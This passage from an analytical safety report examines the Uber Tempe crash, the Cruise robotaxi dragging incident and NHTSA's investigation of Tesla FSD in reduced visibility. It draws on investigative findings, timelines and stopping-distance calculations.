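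At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. The software predicted that she would stay where she was, so it planned to steer around her to the right, the side she was walking towards. It dropped this plan 0.3 seconds later.

Many early accounts of the crash take their numbers from *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which the NTSB published while it was still investigating. It puts the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph, and the decision that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. The final report changes these times to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. The two reports also differ on the braking. Uber told investigators at first that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report describes a more complicated design, with a one-second delay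 followed by an alert. The final figures are preferable because they rest on the fuller investigation.

### How changing labels erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from the typical goal for that type of object and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

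Uber had not programmed the software to assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software might still have predicted from such a person's measured speed and direction that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The NTSB does not fully explain why the software did not label the victim a pedestrian. At one point it attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but in its analysis it says the software could identify pedestrians and did not account for jaywalking. A person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, which may have caused the error, but the investigators did not establish this.

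A wrong label need not have been fatal, because a car that correctly predicts that a "bicycle" is about to enter its lane will brake for it just as it would for a pedestrian. The software did more damage by discarding the tracking history whenever the label changed and starting again as if a new object had appeared. It could not work out her direction from a single position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a short history to build up, the software used the goal attached to that label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car.

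Judging by the width of the road and its lanes, Herzberg walked between 7 and 11 metres sideways from the first detection to the impact. A line through her positions over any full second of that walk would have pointed towards the car's lane. The sensors measured her movement but the software discarded it, so this was an interpretation failure. A certificate for a single image would not have covered it, because such certificates concern small pixel changes, not what the software retains from one moment to the next.

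Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. Its operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to learn to watch for jaywalkers, and several told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on test drives. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the software's limits and added other safeguards to compensate.

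After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and started braking in time to avoid her. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on the case its engineers had most reason to fix. It doesn't show how the new software would handle a different person on a different road.

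### One second without braking

Uber limited how hard the ADS could brake and how quickly braking could increase. Deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared, or rise by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Engineers call this rate of change "jerk", and a low limit on it makes the ride smoother.

If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency. It first suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during this time, but no sound alerted them when the second began.

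If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software calculated whether braking within the limits could prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as it was allowed to. If not, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

This design was flawed because it all but ruled out hard braking for a real obstacle that stayed in the lane. Suppression began only when braking within the limits was already too weak to prevent a collision. One second later, a car travelling at 43 mph would be about 19 metres closer to the obstacle and need even stronger braking. Unless the obstacle had moved away or had never existed, the software would then classify the collision as unavoidable.

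Uber added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. Such braking can lead to rear-end crashes. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't give the number that followed unnecessary braking. The agency accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in an experimental system, but it objected to combining the delay with designing the system not to brake for an unavoidable crash, which left the operator as the only protection.

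Uber later removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an impact and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this result may not hold at 45 mph.

### How much road was left

According to the NTSB, the car was 107 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her and 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. The other distances below, and all the stopping distances, are this report's calculations.

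A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 43 mph (19.2 metres per second) and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 19.2²/14, or about 26 metres. The table uses the recorded speed at each moment, so the stopping distances vary slightly. The distances left are calculated by averaging the speeds recorded between each moment and the impact.

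| Moment | Time to impact | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | 5.6 s | 107 m | 28 m |
| End of the curve before the crash site | 3.9 s | 74 m | 29 m |
| Plan to steer around her | 1.5 s | 28 m | 27 m |
| Emergency decision | 1.2 s | 22 m | 27 m |
| End of the suppression | 0.2 s | 4 m | 23 m |

When the car first detected Herzberg, it had almost four times the distance it needed to stop. Even if it had travelled another 20 metres during a one-second delay before braking, it could have stopped with more than 50 metres to spare. With full braking from the first instant, it could still have stopped within its own deceleration limit until about 1.5 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software was relabelling her as an unknown stationary object.

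By the time of the emergency decision, the car was about 5 metres too close to stop before hitting her. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph and greatly improved her chance of surviving. But the ADS could not have braked that hard even without the suppression. With a jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Within that limit, the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph.

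The one-second suppression of braking removed the last chance to soften the impact, but most of the useful time had passed before it began. The pedestrian had already been within sensor range for more than four seconds, walking towards the car's lane, and the system had not predicted that she would enter it.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, sold as City Safety. The system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and Volvo had designed it to avoid or soften collisions with them at speeds up to 43 mph. It worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's ADS took over.

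Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system had priority, and City Safety now stayed on.

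Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded in Tempe, with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results come from the manufacturer. They are for a speed slightly above the system's stated range and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. The independent evidence supports them but is less precise. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a standard XC90 of the same model year at the same speed towards a motorised dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation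 of equipment avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph.

City Safety, an ordinary production system, would probably have prevented Herzberg's death or made the impact much less severe. The NTSB found that Uber's ADS was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced. City Safety didn't need to plan a route, negotiate junctions or predict traffic, and in this case a simple check for a person in front of the car would have been more useful than Uber's more complex software.

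### What part the darkness played

The crash happened at night, and video from the car makes the road look very dark. Herzberg becomes visible about 2 seconds before impact, first her white shoes and then the bicycle's wheel rims. She was wearing a dark coat, and the bicycle had no side reflectors. From the video alone, a viewer might conclude that nobody could have seen her in time.

The investigators rejected that conclusion. Five of the six street lights near the site were working, including one on each side of the road less than 20 metres from the point of impact. Four days after the crash, police repeated the lighting conditions with an officer of similar height, who wore dark clothing and held a bicycle. Another officer, driving the same Volvo at 5 mph, could see her from 194 metres away. That distance is generous because he was driving slowly and knew that someone would be there. But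 NTSB investigators also visited the site at the same hour and found visibility considerably better than in the video. They concluded that an attentive driver would have seen a crossing pedestrian by the street lights. *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* had described the pedestrian's path as "not directly illuminated", based on the videos.

Darkness affected the automated system less because it had radar and lidar. According to the NTSB's timeline, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before. Elsewhere, the NTSB includes the cameras in the detection at 5.6 seconds. But she appears in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, so radar and lidar probably made the early detection.

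The dark may have contributed indirectly. The software combined data from all three types of sensor to choose its labels, and a clear camera image might have helped it recognise a person, but the investigators did not test this. The record rules out a sensing failure as the main cause, because the car had detected an object at Herzberg's position from 107 metres away. Uber did not restrict testing at night, although it excluded heavy rain and snow.

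### The operator

Video from a camera facing the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes or so, she looked down 23 times. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, almost exactly the period in which the car could have stopped.

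Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to record events for Uber's engineers. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking hard enough to avoid the crash. The car was coming out of a curve when its radar first detected her, and drivers in a curve do not usually look far outside their lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight and she would have been within a driver's normal field of attention.

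The investigators attributed the distraction partly to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. On the first loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators has found the same complacency, so improving a test vehicle's software makes it harder for its operator to stay attentive.

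This means that a company cannot rely on a lone human observer to stop the car. It does not excuse watching television, which Uber's rules prohibited and which could get an operator dismissed.

### How Uber supervised its tests

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. The company then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that this removed a second observer and required the remaining operator to look away from the road occasionally. A colleague in the passenger seat would also have made it difficult for the operator to stream a programme unnoticed.

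Uber's inward-facing cameras could have revealed the problem. From April 2017 to February 2018, the company reviewed some of the videos and caught 18 operators using their phones in violation of its policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But supervisors seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's.

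The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also filled that role. The NTSB called the safety culture inadequate and blamed it for the poor supervision of operators.

After the crash, Uber stopped all testing on public roads. It resumed on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph and with two people in each car. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager.

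### Probable cause and state oversight

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, which the investigators thought might have affected her perception and judgement.

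The probable cause statement does not mention the changing labels, the lost tracking history or the fact that the car had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds. The labelling and tracking errors come under risk assessment, because the NTSB expected an experimental system to make such mistakes and held Uber responsible for preparing for them. That is a sensible way to judge a test programme, but as an explanation of the crash it starts with the operator, who was the last safeguard. In an added statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised the operator, Uber, Herzberg and NHTSA.

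Arizona had required little of Uber. An executive order from 2015 allowed tests without an application. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required developers to submit a written statement about their vehicles only if nobody was inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it submitted nothing. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

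Federal oversight was voluntary. NHTSA invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment but did not evaluate the reports. At the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one. California, by contrast, required companies to apply for a testing permit, and 62 had one.

### What became of the recommendations

The investigation led to six recommendations. NTSB (2019) sent them in letters dated 11 December to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials. NTSB asked for replies within 90 days. The closing dates below come from NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

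| Recipient | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require developers who test on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Still open |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the reports and check for adequate safeguards, including monitoring of operators | Still open |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | No closing date given |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | No closing date given |
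| Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Inform the states about the crash and encourage both of these steps | Closed 15 December 2020 |
| Uber | Complete a formal safety management system | Closed 26 April 2024 |

NHTSA (2020) replied to the NTSB in March of that year, but in June 2026 it still listed both of the NTSB's recommendations to it as open. A closing date alone doesn't prove that the recipient did what the NTSB asked. The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber after another developer had acquired the company's self-driving division.

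### The prosecution

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The plea left open whether the offence would count as a felony, and a court could reduce it to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

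The law journal article describes the car as Level 3 and questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably have been expected to react instantly. She did not need to, because the NTSB's timeline shows that an attentive driver would have had at least 2 seconds. It is harder to say whether Uber could reasonably expect one person to stay that attentive, alone, at night and on a route she had already driven 73 times, and her guilty plea did not settle that question.

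## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

By 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona helped a car when it sent a request, but they did not steer it or watch it continuously. On the evening of 2 October, one of these cars, carrying no passengers, hit a woman whom another driver had just knocked into its path. It stopped with her underneath, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

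Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Cruise blacked out large parts of Exponent's report before filing both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Exponent worked from Cruise's own data and documents, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society described the firm as known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The reports' findings against Cruise are therefore fairly strong evidence, but those in its favour need checking.

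### Seventeen seconds at Market Street

At 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both drove across Market Street towards a crosswalk on the far side. The woman stepped into the crosswalk from the right, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table combines Exponent's measurements with the timeline Koopman pieced together from both reports. Times count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

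| Time | Robotaxi's speed | Events on the road | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 5.5 mph | She enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will clear the lane in time; keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 s | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 s | 15.0 mph | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could collide; does not respond |
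| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | Predicts that neither will enter the robotaxi's path |
| −1.17 s | 17.9 mph | She comes off the Nissan | Detects and labels her only intermittently |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Does not brake yet |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | | Commands braking and a swerve to the right |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her | Registers a side collision |
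| 0.23 s | | The left front wheel runs over her | Continues braking |
| 1.78 s | 0 mph | First stop | |
| 1.83 s | Up to 7.7 mph | The car moves off with her underneath | Starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | | A wheel is slipping against her body | Detects a wheel-speed mismatch and starts to stop |
| 8.8 s | 0 mph | Final stop | |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent found no sensor, hardware or software fault, and it did not list darkness or weather among the causes. In ISO 21448 terms, the triggering condition was an unusual scene.

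### How the software lost her

A lidar first detected the woman 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The software labelled her a pedestrian and tracked her steadily as she crossed Market Street, waited at the corner and entered the second crosswalk. The robotaxi's perception was accurate until the Nissan struck her.

The first weakness was in prediction. The software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the robotaxi's path, but Exponent found that it did not consider whether the two might hit each other, so it did not predict that either might suddenly change direction. Cruise employees described the sequence as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that it is foreseeable for a car to throw a person it hits into another lane.

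Over the next 1.7 seconds she went from the Nissan's bonnet to its roof and then came off the car, in postures very unlike a walking person's. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the robotaxi's software was detecting her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her.

As a safeguard, Cruise had programmed the car to treat an object in the road ahead as a possible person even when it could not reliably label the object, and this made the car brake. But the command to brake came about half a second after the pedestrian landed in the lane, and the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her. Almost all of its hard braking came after the impact, although Cruise's first public statement, which appears in ABC7 News' *Woman injured after being struck by SF hit-and-run driver*, said the car "braked aggressively to minimize the impact".

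### Why it registered a side collision

After any collision, the software had to decide whether to keep the car where it was or pull it out of traffic. According to Exponent, the decision depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car had made contact.

Object classification did not cause the problem here, unlike in Tempe, where changing labels had erased a pedestrian's tracking history. Cruise's collision software sorted objects into only two groups, motor vehicles and everything else, and treated everything else as a vulnerable person, so a correct "pedestrian" label would have led to the same response.

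The software wrongly recorded a side impact. To work out where the car had been hit, it used the object's tracked position just before contact. By then the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidars that supplied this information, though they could still detect one raised leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it.

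Accounts differ on her position at that moment. Exponent reviewed the video frame by frame and concluded that she was face down on the road. According to notes of an interview with a remote operator, she was flung onto the robotaxi's bonnet, and Koopman accepts that she was at least partly on it. Exponent's version is better supported, because Quinn Emanuel could not question the operator. Cruise based its recall on Exponent's version.

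### Why the car moved again

The software responded to the supposed side collision with an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving to the edge of the road. The aim was to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash. The software would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not recognise its position as a place to stop. According to Exponent, the car would not have moved without both this error and its misclassification of the collision. It would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the collision correctly, and a correct map would have shown that it was already where it was supposed to go.

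The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, too short a time for the remote operators in Arizona to intervene. It was already pulling over by the time they connected. Cruise had faced months of complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may explain why the company let a car move off so quickly, though this reason does not appear in the reports.

The left wide-angle camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman infers that its training images had not included legs sticking out from under the car. The lidars' blocked view was a sensing failure, but the dragging was mainly an interpretation failure because the camera had captured her legs. The software also kept no record that a person it had been tracking for more than half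 a minute had disappeared next to the car.

The car finally stopped because one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. The software mistook this for a fault in the vehicle, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. Otherwise, the car could have driven as far as 100 feet.

### Would an attentive driver have hit her?

In a statement released with the reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

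Exponent assumed that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. That total is longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts, but the robotaxi barely braked in that time, and a car that was slowing down would have taken longer to reach the pedestrian. Exponent found that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her, even though the car needed more than a second to stop.

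So a driver in the robotaxi's place would have had to start braking within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Someone who reacted in 2 seconds would just have stopped in time. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, someone who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her at roughly 10 to 15 mph, and someone who took 3 seconds would not have braked before the impact. Exponent is probably right that most drivers taken by surprise would have hit her, but the margin is much smaller than its calculation suggests.

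A driver who had noticed a woman stranded in the next lane might have been expecting a hazard. Exponent puts the average reaction time to an expected hazard at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, which would have been enough. It also says some drivers would have missed the first collision because of headlight glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

That excuse doesn't apply to the robotaxi, which was tracking both the woman and the Nissan and recorded the impact on one of its cameras. According to Exponent's summary, even a reaction to that impact might have come too late. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure, which implies that the software had 2.1 seconds to react.

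The comparison also takes the robotaxi's speed as given. Koopman objects that the car more than doubled its speed while a pedestrian was crossing its lane. California's vehicle code requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to protect them. It is arguable whether the car broke that law, but the extra speed certainly mattered. If the robotaxi had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed, instead of 6.5. At the same deceleration as before, even a driver who took 1.6 seconds to react to her landing would have had just enough room to stop. A careful driver would have kept to the lower speed, but perhaps a typical one would not, since many people do accelerate once a pedestrian has cleared their lane.

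The Cruise car clearly did worse than an alert driver would have when it dragged the pedestrian. Exponent says such a driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of its driverless software. It locates the defect in the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which detects a collision and selects the response. After hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, a car might pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise updated the subsystem and said the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The filing does not explain how the update works or include test results.

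The recall changed only how the car behaved after a collision. It did not address the car's acceleration towards the crosswalk, its failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian, or its late braking, so the recall alone gave no assurance that an updated car would avoid hitting her.

Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. If such collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one in that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. One crash is not enough to establish the true rate, but it makes the lower rate look doubtful.

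NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 16 October 2023 to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency analysed data that included 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. In all five, the car took evasive action. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had ceased operating. It did not say whether the cars had been cautious enough before a collision.

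### The incomplete disclosure

Cruise's poor disclosure to regulators did more than its perception errors to end its service in California. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. In briefings that day for NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed it, but the internet connection was poor and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof of an intent to mislead, although it interviewed only Cruise's side. The California department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In Koopman's view, this was arguably more because the department felt duped than because of the crash. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned and it cut 24% of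 its workforce.

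## Tesla Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust: the federal investigation since 2024

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone, whereas the Uber and Cruise cars also had lidar. FSD is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and turns at junctions, on city streets as well as motorways. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which FSD had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust, apparently without detecting that its cameras could no longer see the road ahead.

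### The death at Rimrock

Shortly after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, a two-vehicle collision obstructed one lane of Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. Two people got out of a Toyota 4Runner to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene, according to an Arizona Department of Public Safety statement reported by the broadcaster KQED.

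NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November. Both dates may be right, because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, which computer records often use.

At that time of year the sun sets over Rimrock at about 5:15 p.m., so it was almost on the horizon. Glare is therefore the most likely problem for the cameras, but only if the car was heading roughly south-west, and NHTSA does not give its direction. The agency lists sun glare, fog and dust as the conditions in its first four crashes but does not say which crash involved which condition.

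Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, 212 days after the date NHTSA gives for it. The deadline in the standing order runs from the day a company learns of a crash. NHTSA does not give that day, so the delay alone doesn't prove a breach. Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day, 28 June. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives both dates but does not say that the report led to the update.

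### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 with a two-page paper, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. The paper covers an estimated 2,410,002 cars and four crashes that Tesla had reported under the standing order. At the time, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was promising robotaxis without steering wheels for 2026. ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reported that NHTSA would have to approve such cars and was unlikely to do so during the investigation.

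The evaluation took 17 months, more than twice the agency's target. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the agency had added the 2025 and 2026 model years, bringing the total to an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The number of crashes had risen to nine, with one death and one reported injury. Very little is public about most of the crashes. The details of the early Model 3 crashes in the table come from Engadget's *Tesla's FSD is under federal investigation after four reduced-visibility crashes*.

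| Crashes | How NHTSA learned of them | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Rimrock, November 2023 | Report under the standing order | A 2021 Model Y hit a stopped Toyota and killed a woman on foot |
| Three crashes, March to May 2024 | Reports under the standing order | All three cars were Model 3s; one crash caused an injury |
| Three crashes added during the evaluation | Reports 13781-7964, 13781-8977 and 13781-9267 | FSD was on and visibility was reduced |
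| Two more crashes added during the evaluation | Tesla | FSD was on and visibility was reduced; NHTSA gives no report numbers |

NHTSA's most specific finding is that FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path" in each of the additional crashes the agency discovered in Tesla's answers. If the cameras never registered the vehicle, the software had no data on it. But if the software was tracking a vehicle that then vanished into the glare, the disappearance was good evidence of a camera problem, because vehicles do not disappear from the road. Discarding such a track would resemble the error that Uber's software made in Tempe. NHTSA has not published how many crashes involved each failure.

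The public record has so few details largely because Tesla asks NHTSA to keep them confidential. According to Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, in 99.9% of its crash reports the company blacks out the crash narrative, the software version and the field showing whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Without the software version, a reader often can't tell whether Autopilot or FSD was driving.

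The Washington Post sued to obtain such records. A federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions are confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not persuaded that NHTSA had shown the same for data on the operational design domain.

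Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) explains why the company wanted its first answers in this investigation kept confidential. Tesla argued that competitors could use the answers to improve their own vehicles and internal investigations, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. The competitive argument is reasonable for details of the software but much weaker for basic facts about a crash on a public road, such as whether the sun was in front of the car.

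### Why nine is probably too low

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period it was studying.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, explains that the agency had found numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. The reports NHTSA (2025) listed when it opened the audit include 13781-7181, which covers one of the first four crashes in the visibility investigation.

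NHTSA kept looking for more cases. In December 2025 it asked for data on 22 reported incidents, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). On 3 March 2026 it asked for data on eight, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). When it opened the engineering analysis two weeks later, it named six recent incidents as potentially related. If all six are found to be related, the total will be 15.

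Even with a complete count, NHTSA could not calculate a failure rate without knowing how far FSD drives in glare, fog and dust, and how often it handles those conditions without failing.

### What Tesla's software allegedly fails to do

NHTSA has changed its description of the alleged defect. In October 2024 it described a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent the following month, was similarly broad, covering any failure to fully detect such conditions or respond to them. Since March 2026 NHTSA has alleged that FSD's degradation detection fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

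NHTSA has to show that FSD failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or detected it too late to give the driver a useful warning. It does not have to prove that FSD should be able to drive through thick dust. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the system either did not detect the conditions or gave no alert until just before impact.

How early a warning has to come depends on how quickly the driver reacts. The table repeats the earlier stopping example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, for three reaction times.

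| Driver's reaction time | Distance from the obstacle when the warning must come | Time to impact at constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 105 m | 3.5 s |
| 2.5 seconds | 150 m | 5 s |
| 5 seconds | 225 m | 7.5 s |

In fog with a visibility range of 150 metres, even a black truck only begins to stand out from the background at that distance. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would need the warning at that moment, and one who is looking at a phone would need it sooner. Degradation detection therefore has to recognise the fog itself and warn the driver before an obstacle is visible.

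The car could also slow down. If the software can recognise a stopped vehicle only from 60 metres away, then with a one-second delay and the same braking, the car can stop in time from about 21.5 metres per second (48 mph), but not from 30 (67 mph). NHTSA's current wording doesn't include slowing down. A system that gave a clear and timely warning but continued at full speed would arguably not have the alleged defect, although a distracted driver might still crash.

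### How NHTSA defines reduced visibility

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), defines reduced visibility as circumstances, such as airborne particles or light sources, "that the vehicle cannot clear" and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them. A bright light may also fall outside it if the camera can compensate by changing its exposure.

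This definition of reduced visibility is based on how conditions affect the software and sets no threshold in metres. It suits a defect investigation, because a low sun may blind one camera and leave another unaffected. However, nobody can use it to measure how often a car encounters such conditions without first knowing how well that car's perception system works. A better camera would reduce the number of "reduced visibility" situations even if the weather stayed the same.

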